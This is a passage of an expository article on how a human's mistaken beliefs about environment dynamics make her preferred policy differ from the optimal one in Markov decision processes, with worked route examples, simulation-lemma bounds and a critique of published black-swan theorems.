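# Optimal policies and human-preferred policies when the human misjudges how the environment works

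## The optimal policy and the preferred policy defined

In the theory of decision-making over time, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an optimal policy is one that brings the highest expected total reward. Which policy is optimal depends on what counts as reward and on how the environment responds to actions. An agent is whatever acts on a person's behalf, usually a robot or a program. Because people are often wrong or unsure about the environment, a person can want exactly the outcome her agent is working towards and still prefer that it act differently.

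*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) describes a fully waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain may damage the robot would rather it keep to covered areas, so on a wet day its best route may differ from the one she prefers. She and the designer both want the package delivered and the robot intact, but they disagree about what rain does to the robot.

The policy that would serve a person best can differ from the policy she would pick. This difference matters to anyone who writes goals for a machine, trains one on human approval, or must decide whether to follow an instruction based on a mistake.

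### The Markov decision process

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities are called the dynamics, or transition function, written T here. "Markov" refers to the assumption that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

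A policy π can depend on the whole history so far and can choose actions at random. The simplest policies assign one fixed action to each state. Grand-Clément remarks that these are the easiest to put into practice, and that a randomised policy may be hard to explain in a field like healthcare, where it would mean choosing a patient's treatment at random.

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

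V_T(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and the expectation is the average over all paths possible under π and T, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, ten steps with a reward of −1 each add up to about −6.5 instead of −10. Tasks that are certain to end don't need discounting, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly set γ to 1 and assume terminal states, after which no further reward arrives.

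### One reward, two sets of dynamics

The human has her own idea of the dynamics, T_H, which is the transition function she believes is correct. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses two such models, one for the robot and one for the human's beliefs about it. These models share the states and the starting point but may differ in actions, dynamics and discount. The basic case is narrower because only T and T_H differ, and everything else, including the reward, is the same in both models.

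Each model has a best policy. The optimal policy π* maximises V_T(π), the value under the true dynamics. The preferred policy π_H maximises the value under the believed dynamics, V_{T_H}(π), with the same reward. Gong defines a human's expectation of an agent in just this way, as the optimal policy for her reward function and her belief about the agent's dynamics. The value loss is what following her policy costs in the real world:

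value loss = V_T(π*) − V_T(π_H)

Both terms in the loss use the true dynamics T, so the human's beliefs affect it only through the policy she picks. The loss is never negative, because no policy has a higher value than π* under T. Several policies may be optimal under her model but differ in true value, in which case the loss depends on which one she picks.

Varying beliefs while holding the reward fixed requires care about what the reward depends on. If it depends on the next state, as in Grand-Clément's definition, a fall can have its own penalty, however likely anyone thinks a fall is. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it may already include the expected penalty for falling, and someone who misjudges the chance of a fall will then look like someone with different values. Making "fallen" a separate state avoids this confusion.

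Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, similarly separate goals from beliefs. They give the human a preference over lotteries, which are probability distributions over entire futures, and this preference need not involve any belief about the environment. Her beliefs matter when she compares unfinished stretches of behaviour, because she has to imagine how each will continue. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and one of two stretches of behaviour takes it to the left edge. A person who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right favours that stretch, while a person who thinks the left edge is a dead end favours the other. Both have the same goal and would rank finished journeys in the same order.

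The two policies can differ even when the human misjudges only the probabilities and not the rewards. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem about this for a process with three states and two steps. Under some dynamics and rewards, a person who sees every reward correctly but distorts the probabilities ends up with a different optimal policy. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

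### A short route and a long one

Suppose an agent has to get from a start to a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. The short route takes 4 steps along a ledge, where the agent has a probability p of falling and receiving a further −100. The long route takes 10 steps and is safe. A fall can happen only on the last step of the ledge and ends the trip, so the agent takes all 4 steps either way. Without discounting, the expected return is −4 − 100p for the short route and −10 for the long one.

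| Chance of a fall, p | Short route | Long route | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −5 | −10 | short |
| 0.20 | −24 | −10 | long |

Suppose the true chance is 0.01 but the human believes it is 0.20. She uses the values in the lower row and prefers the long route, which she believes is better by 14. The upper row gives the true values, −10 for the long route and −5 for the short one, so her preferred policy loses 5 relative to the optimal policy. If the two chances are swapped, she sends the agent along the ledge because she believes the short route is worth −5. Its true value is −24, so her preferred policy loses 14.

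Knox and colleagues use a closely related quantity, regret, which shows how much of the value loss arises at each step. The regret of an action in a given state is the best value attainable from that state minus the best value still attainable once the agent has taken the action. The expected sum of the regrets along the agent's path is the value loss. In the route example, the entire loss of 5 arises at the first junction, because an agent that has turned onto the long route acts optimally from then on.

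These are expectations, so value loss measures the quality of the decision, not the luck of a particular trip. With p at 0.01, one trip in a hundred along the ledge ends in a fall and a total cost of 104, but the short route was the right choice even on that trip. Knox and colleagues give the opposite example of someone who buys a winning lottery ticket, which is a poor decision with a lucky outcome.

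The example resembles a design that Shaheen, West and Zhang used with human participants in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. In their grid maps, the reward is -1 for each step, -100 for a hole and +10 for reaching a cookie. They solved each map twice, once for stable ground and once for slippery ground, where an agent on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole. They chose maps on which the two solutions take clearly different paths, so that a participant's choice of path can show which kind of ground she has in mind.

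### Ways of knowing too little

The human in the route example has a single, wrong estimate. Such errors can be systematic. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, recall a classic finding that people's judgements about projectiles fit the old Aristotelian impetus theory better than Newton's mechanics, because people ignore or underestimate inertia. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) includes the case of a person who believes the environment is more deterministic than it is. An estimate can also be completely wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a supervisor who faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and mixes up which is which, so her T_H assigns probability 0 wherever T assigns probability 1.

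A person may instead be uncertain about p. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the ledge is sound, with p = 0.01, and that it is crumbling, with p = 0.39. The average is 0.20, so for a single trip she values the short route at −24 and prefers the long one, just as she would if she were certain that p = 0.20. Over many trips, however, she can learn from experience, while someone certain of 0.20 would not change her estimate. By Bayes' rule, four trips along the ledge without a fall would raise her probability that it is sound from 50% to about 87%. Her average estimate of p would drop to just below 0.06, and she would value the short route at about −9.8, slightly better than the long one.

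Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, set out the standard treatment. The planner starts with a prior distribution over transition functions, updates it after each observed move, and treats the history so far as part of the state. This gives a larger MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose dynamics the planner does know. Its solution takes into account both the reward that trying the ledge might lose and the value of what a trial would reveal. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls a policy that maximises expected reward under the prior Bayes-optimal. For a person with a spread of beliefs, this policy takes the place of π_H. Guez and colleagues add that in the real MDP it can never be expected to outperform the policy that is optimal when the dynamics are known, though the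 two perform equally well if, for instance, the prior puts all its weight on the true dynamics.

A person may be able to list the possibilities without knowing how likely each one is. Robust MDPs, the main subject of Grand-Clément's notes, treat uncertain transition probabilities as a kind of two-player game in which the opponent picks the dynamics. If p could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.39, a planner guarding against the worst case values the short route at −43. She is no longer maximising expected reward, so the definition of π_H does not cover her.

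A person may also not know that an option exists. Suppose the example includes a safe tunnel, only 3 steps long, that the human has never heard of. Even if she correctly believes that p is 0.01, she picks the ledge, worth −5, because she never considers the tunnel, worth −3. She loses 2 without having a false belief about anything she has thought of.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models this case. The decision maker starts out aware of only some states and actions, and her policy can use only the actions she is aware of. Her problem leaves out the other actions entirely unless she realises that there may be more. In that case she also has an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and has some probability of revealing a new action. That probability can depend on how many actions remain to be found and on how long she has already looked. It rises for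 someone looking for the on/off button on a new phone, since each spot she rules out leaves fewer to try, but falls for a mathematician who has spent a long time searching for a proof without success.

Halpern and colleagues think unknown states are much less troublesome than unknown actions, and a device in Lee and colleagues' paper may explain why. A person's model can include a state she cannot perceive if it gives that state zero probability of ever being reached. The state then has no influence on her decisions, and her ignorance of it is treated as another wrong probability in T_H. The model could also include an unknown action by specifying that it leads nowhere useful, but this would give her a belief about the tunnel when she has none.

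### Other reasons to choose differently

A person may send the agent the long way round because she cares more about falls, even if she has no mistaken belief about the ledge. If she sets the penalty for a fall at 1,000 instead of 100, and knows that p is 0.01, the short route is worth −14 to her and the long one is optimal under her own reward. Better information about the ledge would not change her mind.

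She may also weigh risks differently from their expected value. Lee and colleagues give an example from the psychology of choice, in which most people would pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. They model this as a distortion in how people perceive values and probabilities. A buyer who says the chance is 3% has a mistaken T_H, but if she says it is 1% and still pays, her beliefs are correct and her attitude to risk explains the choice.

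Being unable to see the current state is a different problem from misjudging the dynamics. Suppose the ledge is treacherous when wet and sound when dry, and the human knows this, with the right probabilities, but cannot tell from where she stands whether it is wet today. Her dynamics are correct, but she lacks an observation. The model for her situation is a partially observable MDP, in which a policy has to work from observations and the beliefs they support about the state. The distinction depends partly on how the problem is formulated. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) notes that any Bayes-adaptive problem can be recast as a partially observable one by treating the unknown dynamics as a hidden part of the state. The uncertainty in a Bayes-adaptive problem is usually about how the world works, while in other partially observable problems it is usually about the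 world's current condition.

Limited planning is the cause most easily mistaken for false belief. The person has the right dynamics and the right reward but fails to work out which policy is best. Gong distinguishes human biases in rewards, beliefs about dynamics, and computation, then assumes near-rational choice to study beliefs alone. Reddy and colleagues likewise assume that a user's actions are close to optimal given her beliefs, whereas earlier methods attributed poor actions to random noise, known biases in planning, or sensitivity to risk. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for limited planning. They represent the human's reasoning by a "planning function", which maps a model to the set of policies she thinks the agent might select, and that set need not contain the optimal ones.

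A famous case of surprising machine behaviour illustrates limited planning rather than a misunderstanding of the environment. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game struck expert commentators as strange, possibly a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The experts knew the rules of Go, which settle exactly what each move does to the board, but they could not search far enough ahead, or judge the resulting positions well enough, to see what the move was worth. The opponent's replies are also part of what a player faces, and nobody knew those in advance. However, the value of a Go position under perfect play by both sides follows from the rules alone, so with unlimited computation the commentators could have found it without learning anything new about the game.

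### What "prefer" can mean

The claim that a person prefers one policy to another is ambiguous, and this ambiguity may cause some apparent disagreements about machines that override people's wishes.

On one reading, the human ranks policies by her present beliefs. She prefers π to π′ when V_{T_H}(π) is higher than V_{T_H}(π′), and the policy she ranks highest, π_H, is her "preferred policy". Her instructions and approval will normally express this ranking, since she has no other beliefs to consult.

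The human's informed preference is the ranking of policies she would have if she knew the true dynamics. Reddy and colleagues use a version of this for single actions, the user's "action intent", which is the action she would have taken with perfect knowledge of the real dynamics. Gong gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that stays out of the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. The user rates it poorly, but would have rated it well had she known about the hardwood. Some technical papers build this reading into their definitions. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), one policy is preferred over another when it has the higher average reward in the MDP itself, with no separate believed dynamics. The policy at the top of her informed ranking is π* if knowing T changes her forecasts but not her reward. This condition is an assumption about people and does not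 follow from the mathematics.

She may also prefer to let a better-informed agent choose. This preference is about who decides, and she can hold it without learning anything more about the ledge. Suppose the human who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.39 is sure that the agent knows which and shares her reward. She expects it to take the short route if p is 0.01, for −5, and the long route if p is 0.39, for −10. Her expected reward from delegating is therefore −7.5, compared with −10 for the long route, the best she can choose herself. So she prefers to delegate, even though she ranks the long route above the short one. A human who is certain that p is 0.20 has no such reason to delegate. If the agent sets off along the ledge, she thinks it is making a mistake that lowers the expected reward by 14.

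## When the two policies coincide and what is lost when they differ

In the route example, if p is the chance of a fall, the short route is worth −4 − 100p and the long route is worth −10. The two are equally good when p is 0.06, the short route is better when p is lower, and the long route is better when p is higher. A human with the right reward therefore chooses correctly whenever her estimate of p is on the same side of 0.06 as the true chance.

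A very large error can be harmless. If the true chance is 0.07 and she believes it is 0.90, she values the ledge at −94 instead of −11, but she still takes the long route, which is optimal. If she believes the chance is 0.05, her error is only 0.02, but she values the ledge at −9, sends the agent along it and loses 1 compared with the long route.

When her estimate is on the wrong side of 0.06, she loses the true difference in value between the routes, which is 100 times the distance from the true p to 0.06. A worse estimate doesn't increase this loss. If the true p is 0.01, she loses 5 whether she estimates 0.07 or 0.99. Her error still limits the loss, because an estimate on the wrong side of 0.06 must be further from the true p than 0.06 is. The loss is therefore never more than 100 times the error, and a small error can change her choice only when the two routes are nearly equal in value.

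### A condition for agreement

The same reasoning applies to any number of policies. Let e(π) be the amount by which the human overrates a policy, with a negative number meaning that she underrates it:

e(π) = V_{T_H}(π) − V_T(π)

She ranks π* at least as high as another policy π when V_T(π*) + e(π*) is at least V_T(π) + e(π), which is the same as

e(π) − e(π*) ≤ V_T(π*) − V_T(π)

The right-hand side is the amount by which π* truly outperforms π. The optimal policy is also a preferred policy exactly when this inequality holds for every π, so her errors do no harm unless they favour some other policy over π* by more than that amount. If she overrates all the policies equally, for example because she is too optimistic about a stretch of path they all share, her ranking stays correct.

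A simpler condition is enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose she values π* correctly and overrates no other policy. Then, for every π,

V_{T_H}(π) ≤ V_T(π) ≤ V_T(π*) = V_{T_H}(π*)

The first inequality holds because she does not overrate π*, the second because π* is optimal, and the equality because she is right about π*. No policy looks better to her than π*, so π* is also a preferred policy. Another policy can look equally good to her only if both inequalities are equalities, and then it really is equally good. Her value loss is therefore zero however she breaks ties.

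The human who believes 0.90 when the truth is 0.07 meets this condition. She is right about the long route, which is optimal, and far too pessimistic about the ledge. Pessimism about the alternatives cannot make her prefer a worse policy, because it only lowers her estimates of policies she should reject anyway.

The human can prefer a suboptimal policy because she underrates π* or overrates a rival. When she believes 0.20 and the truth is 0.01, she underrates the optimal ledge route by 19, more than its true lead of 5, so she picks the long route. When she believes 0.01 and the truth is 0.20, the long route is optimal, but she overrates the ledge by 19, more than its true deficit of 14, so she picks the ledge. Either kind of error can also be too small to change her choice. If she believes 0.05 and the truth is 0.01, she underrates the ledge by 4, which is less than its lead, and still picks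 it.

Not knowing about a policy affects the human's choice in the same way as underrating it. For example, not knowing about a tunnel does her no harm if the tunnel is worse than the best route she knows.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, deliberately build this kind of pessimism into a planner. Their algorithm learns an unfamiliar MDP by acting in it, and counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results well. When planning, it replaces all the other states with a single state that gives no reward and cannot be left. Since they assume that rewards are never negative, this model never overestimates a policy's value, apart from small estimation errors. If the optimal policy stays within the known states, the model also values it correctly, and the condition for agreement holds.

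If the optimal policy leaves the known states, the cautious model may underrate it and the planner may not choose it. Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit" lemma shows that either some policy in the cautious model comes within α of the best return over a given number of steps, or some policy reaches an unknown state in that time with a probability above α divided by the largest possible return. A planner that loses a lot of return through caution therefore has a fair chance of discovering the loss if it explores.

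The more rivals there are, the harder it is for the human to overrate none of them. Suppose there are ten ledges, each with a true p of 0.07, so the long route is still optimal. If each of her ten estimates independently has a 10% chance of falling below 0.06, there is about a 65% chance that at least one does. She will then send the agent along the ledge that looks safest to her instead of the long route.

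### How much a wrong model can cost

The value loss can also be written in terms of her errors:

value loss = e(π_H) − e(π*) − [V_{T_H}(π_H) − V_{T_H}(π*)]

The bracket is the advantage she thinks her policy has over π*. It is never negative, so the loss is at most e(π_H) − e(π*). When she believes 0.20 and the truth is 0.01, this upper limit is 19. She thinks the long route is better by 14, so the actual loss is 19 − 14 = 5.

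Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same step in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to work out what an agent loses by planning with a wrong model. This step reduces the problem to the simpler question of how far wrong dynamics can distort the value of a single policy. The general answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to find out how accurate a learned model has to be.

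If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the human puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If the true chance of a fall is 0.01 and she believes it is 0.20, her error at that step is 0.19. Lobel and Parr sum the absolute differences between the true and believed probabilities, which gives 2δ.

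Let D be the largest error she can make in valuing a policy, from any starting state. Two errors contribute to it at each step. She puts up to δ of the probability on the wrong next states, and since the values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), this changes her valuation by at most γδ/(1 − γ). She also misjudges the value of the next state itself, by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD. Together these give

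D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

She may underrate π* by this much and overrate π_H by this much, so the limit on the loss is twice as large:

value loss ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 18, but no loss can exceed 10, so the limit rules nothing out. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.8, which rules out losses between 1.8 and 10. The limit stops being informative once δ reaches (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.056 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. If rewards can be as high as R_max instead of 1, both the limit and the largest possible value are multiplied by R_max, as in the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives.

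*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the error from a wrong model of the environment as quadratic in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which makes long tasks difficult. It notes that errors about the reward are less severe. In Lobel and Parr's statement of the lemma, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes a policy's value by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.1 when γ is 0.9. Misplacing 0.01 of the probability at every step can change it by up to 0.9. By these bounds, a small mistake about how the world works can make a person misjudge a plan by more than a small mistake about how much each step is worth.

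Kearns and Singh's original version looks different because it limits the error in each transition probability separately. To predict returns to within ε, every probability must be accurate to the order of (ε/NHG)², where N is the number of states, H the number of steps ahead and G the largest return over those steps. With H and G fixed, doubling the number of states requires probabilities four times as accurate. The newer version avoids this dependence on N by limiting the total error over all next states.

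### A tighter limit

Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overcounts. It allows the human's model to misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, even after the misplaced shares add up to more than the whole. They track the overlap between the two models instead, which is the probability that both assign to the same states. At least 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t is left after t steps. Only the rest can produce a difference in reward, of at most 1 per step. Adding this up over time gives

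D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

They also construct a pair of MDPs whose values differ by exactly this amount, so no smaller limit on D holds in general. Doubling the limit on D gives a new limit on the value loss.

| Discount γ | Error δ | Largest possible value | Loss limit, usual lemma | Loss limit, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
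| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 19.8 | 18.0 |

The improvement is large where the usual limit is too loose to rule anything out, but small where that limit was already useful. Even the better limit allows a person with δ = 0.1 to lose almost everything, and a simple case shows that this loss can occur.

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers at each step. The left lever gives a reward of 0.9 and has a one-in-ten chance of moving the agent permanently to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step. The right lever gives no reward and has a one-in-ten chance of moving the agent permanently to a room that gives none. The human believes each lever leads to the other lever's room, so δ is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, pulling the left lever until the agent moves is actually worth 9.47 and pulling the right one is worth 0, but she values both at 4.74. If she chooses the right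 lever, she loses 9.47 out of a possible 10.

Such a loss requires mistakes at every step, about rooms whose values are almost as far apart as possible. Most mistakes do less damage. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with an average, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action in the model. A mistake about a path that neither π* nor π_H would take therefore adds nothing to the limit on the loss. In the route example, the human misjudges one step of one route, so the errors cannot compound, and the limit of 100 times the error is far more useful than the general lemma.

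### Wrong models that give the right values

Some mistakes have no effect on value even when the agent runs into them all the time. An exact form of the simulation lemma, given in Jamieson's slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, shows why. A mistake about a state and action matters only by how much it changes the expected value of the next state. The total error in a policy's value is the discounted sum of these changes along the path the policy would take in the wrong model. If the human confuses two states that have the same value, the change is zero.

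Suppose the first step of the long route leads to a ford, but the human believes it leads to a bridge. Either way, the agent is safe and needs 9 more steps. The human puts all the probability on the wrong next state, so δ is 1, its largest possible value, and a limit based on δ can't rule out even the largest loss. But she still correctly values the long route at −10.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turns this observation into a principle for building models. The definition uses the Bellman update, a standard step in planning. It starts with a guess v at the value of every state and replaces each guess with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

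new v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

The expectation depends on the policy and the dynamics. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The models can differ on where an action leads, as long as the differences average out in the updates.

Value equivalence guarantees correct planning if the set of functions includes the true value function of every policy under consideration. Updating a policy's true value function under the true dynamics leaves it unchanged. If the human's model produces the same update, it leaves that function unchanged too. When γ is below 1, each model has only one function per policy that the update leaves unchanged, so she assigns every policy its true value. Every e(π) is then zero, and her preferred policy is optimal among those she is considering.

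Grimm argues that a program with limited capacity should use it on the aspects of the environment that affect value, and that several successful programs already do something like this, including MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), points out that ordinary methods of learning a model don't account for what the model is for, so they may devote effort to details irrelevant to the task.

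A human's model of the environment may be good enough for one task but not for another, because a policy's value depends on the reward. Suppose the human also wants the agent to stay dry and sets a penalty of 5 for using the ford. The long route is now worth −15, but she still values it at −10 because she expects a bridge. If the true chance of a fall is 0.07, and she knows it, the ledge is worth −11 and is now optimal. She sends the agent the long way and gets 4 less than the ledge would have given her. The same mistaken belief about the river did no harm before she added the penalty.

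Value equivalence is also stricter than a correct choice requires. The human who believes 0.90 instead of 0.07 misjudges the ledge's value by 83 but still picks the right route, because choosing a policy only requires ranking the best one first. She needs correct values when she uses them for another decision, such as how much to pay for a safer ledge.

### Distorted probabilities

So far the human's errors could take any form. In a paper on black swans published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Lee and colleagues study errors with a regular pattern. They use two functions from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risks. The first, w, distorts probabilities. It leaves 0, 1 and one value in between unchanged, and shifts the rest up or down. The second, u, distorts rewards. Both preserve order, so a more likely event still looks more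 likely and a larger reward never looks smaller. The paper's first three theorems concern whether a person who plans with these distortions still finds the optimal policy.

Theorem 1 states that the two policies coincide when there is only one step. The proof compares the rewards R(s, a) of the available actions. Since u preserves their order, the action with the highest reward still ranks first after distortion. This is correct if the action alone determines the reward, but then the dynamics don't affect the choice and w has nothing to distort.

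The route example has a single choice between two routes, and a human who misjudges the ledge gets it wrong. Her reward depends on whether the agent falls, so she needs the probability of a fall to compare the routes. Theorem 1 does not cover that kind of choice, including Lee and colleagues' own example of buying insurance, which they model in two steps: the customer chooses, then ends up insured, unharmed or ruined. They infer from the theorem that a short horizon may reduce the effect of human irrationality. The proof doesn't support this for choices with uncertain outcomes, however short the horizon is.

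Lee and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that the two policies also agree over any number of steps when the environment has only two states, but a small example contradicts the theorem as stated. They reason that w preserves the order of probabilities, so the action more likely to reach the better state still looks more likely to reach it.

The two states are B and G, and the agent starts in B with two steps left. Action a gives an immediate reward of 1 and reaches G with probability 0.3, while action b gives no immediate reward and reaches G with probability 0.7. At the last step, the agent receives 4 if it is in G and 1 if it is in B, where it takes action a again. Rewards are not discounted. The human sees every reward correctly but perceives 0.3 as 0.4 and 0.7 as 0.6.

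| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| True chance of reaching G | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| True value | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Perceived chance of reaching G | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Perceived value | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The optimal action is b, but she prefers a and loses 0.2. Her distortion satisfies Lee and colleagues' definition, which allows w to raise low probabilities of a gain and lower high ones. It also preserves order, since b still looks more likely to reach G, but it shrinks the difference between the two chances from 0.4 to 0.2. Being in G instead of B is worth 3 at the last step, so the true advantage of b is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the immediate reward of 1 from a. She perceives an advantage of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than 1.

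The appendix proof rules out this case by setting all rewards before the last step to zero. This step is based on an assumption said to be in the problem formulation, but the reference to the relevant section is broken, and the main text contains no such assumption. *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a set of talk slides, also states the theorem without this assumption.

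With the assumption added, the argument works, provided that the distorted probabilities still sum to 1. If the only reward comes at the end and there are only two states, the best action is always the one more likely to lead towards the better state, and w preserves that comparison. Similarly, a traveller at the ledge who cares only about arriving, not the number of steps, needs to know which route has the lower chance of a fall, but not how large either chance is. Once she has to weigh a fall against six extra steps, the size of the chance matters.

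Theorem 3, mentioned earlier, shows that the two policies can differ with three states and two steps. Its proof assumes that they agree for every possible reward and shows that w would then have to leave all probabilities unchanged. The two-state example shows that the policies can also differ with only two states, which does not contradict the theorem. For a concrete case of the policies differing, suppose a customer faces a 2% chance of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. The expected loss is 20, so buying is optimal. If she treats the 2% as 1%, she expects to lose only 10, so she declines and gives up an expected gain of 5.

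This customer underweights a rare loss, as people do under Lee and colleagues' definition when a loss is below a certain probability. But the people in Lee and colleagues' example overpay to avoid a 1% risk. The definition predicts this only if people start to overweight losses at a probability below 1%.

Lee and colleagues conclude from the three theorems that the discrepancy between the two policies grows with the number of states and the length of the horizon. The theorems don't establish a trend, because none of them measures how large or how common the discrepancies are.

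### Misjudged value and lost value

Theorem 4 concerns what Lee and colleagues call black swans in an unchanging environment. A black swan is a state-action pair that occurs with some small probability, but that the human treats as impossible and whose loss she greatly underestimates. One of their illustrations is the death of Victor Prather in 1961. After testing a space suit on a high-altitude balloon, he came down over the ocean and opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air. He then slipped into the water, his suit filled, and he drowned. The planners had treated the open faceplate as a minor detail.

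The first case in the theorem is a person who estimates values from her experience. As the horizon grows, her estimates converge to the values that would be correct if the world were as she perceives it. More experience does not bring them to the true values, because she perceives each new observation with the same distortion.

The theorem then gives a lower limit on the gap between the perceived and the true value of a policy. Up to a constant factor, it is

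[(R_max − R_bs) ε_min − R_bs ε_bs] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max²

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, and R_bs is the size beyond which the human underestimates a loss by more than C. The probability of a black swan is at least ε_min and less than ε_bs. The gap grows as she underestimates disasters by more and as more losses fall into the range she misjudges.

The limit is positive only under certain conditions. Because ε_min is smaller than ε_bs, the first bracket is negative unless R_bs is less than half of R_max. If the human misjudges only the worst losses, the formula gives a negative number, which any gap exceeds.

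The theorem also assumes that the human is mistaken about rewards. In the basic case, she knows how bad every outcome is and is wrong only about the dynamics, so no event meets the definition of a black swan and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem compares two values of the same policy, although Lee and colleagues present it as a measure of how far misperception inevitably takes a person from the optimal policy. Value loss compares the true values of two different policies, so the gap in the theorem can be very large without any loss. For example, the human who believes 0.90 when the truth is 0.07 misjudges the value of the ledge by 83 but has no value loss. A person can also overlook a disaster and still choose well if every policy open to her carries the same risk of it, because she overrates them all by the same amount and still ranks the best one first.

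## Goals left unstated because the human misjudges what is possible

A tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to travel above ground through the city centre. She wants to see the centre but doesn't say so because she thinks every route passes through it. Some roads are closed for construction, so her agent takes her by metro, and she reaches the museum without seeing the centre. This example comes from *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2026), in which Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues study goals that people leave unstated because they think any plan would achieve them.

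The agent knows the city better than the tourist does, but it still serves her badly because she gave it only the part of her reward function that she thought she needed to state under T_H. If it had the complete function, including the value she places on the centre, it could find the best route for her.

The same thing can happen on the ledge. Suppose the human believes that a railing makes falls impossible, so she writes down a reward of −1 per step and leaves out the −100 for a fall. Under T_H the omission is harmless, since the agent takes the ledge and arrives in 4 steps. In reality there is no railing, and the chance of a fall is 0.20. Even though the agent knows the true dynamics, it still values the ledge at −4 and the long route at −10, because the written reward has no penalty for a fall. It therefore takes the ledge, which is worth −24 under her own reward, 14 less than the long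 route.

### Why "is that all?" is the wrong question

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the outcome of every action is certain and a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea, hoping it will use good leaves. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. She suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but she doesn't know that it can't climb ladders.

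The robot can't carry out the human's plan, but it can work out what state the plan would produce if her beliefs were true. That state includes good tea and a used ladder. Everything she wants must be in it, so the robot only has to find out which parts matter to her.

If someone wants tea, asking her whether tea is all she wants would not reveal that it should contain water. She would never think to mention water, because she can't imagine making tea without it. She can, however, say whether she would mind tea made without water. In a 2025 preprint, Tulli and colleagues likewise rely on people being able to recognise a state they want when asked about it, even though they may be unable to list their unstated goals in advance.

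Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their method on 25 standard planning problems. They deleted one fact from each goal, altered the human's model at random, and counted the questions needed to find a plan that was sure to satisfy the original goal. In 13 problems the robot asked nothing, because it could bring about everything the human expected. In the other 12, the average number of questions ranged from 2.6 to 29.3. The method avoided few questions in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks. In one problem there, the robot averaged 7.3 questions, compared with the 8 needed to ask about every candidate fact.

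### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan extended the idea to MDPs in *Expectation Alignment*. In their account, the human starts with expectations about which states the agent will visit or avoid, then writes a reward function that she believes will produce that behaviour.

Her expectation set is a list of limits on how often the agent visits certain states. Each entry has the form

Σ x^π(s) ⋈ k, summed over the states s in a chosen set

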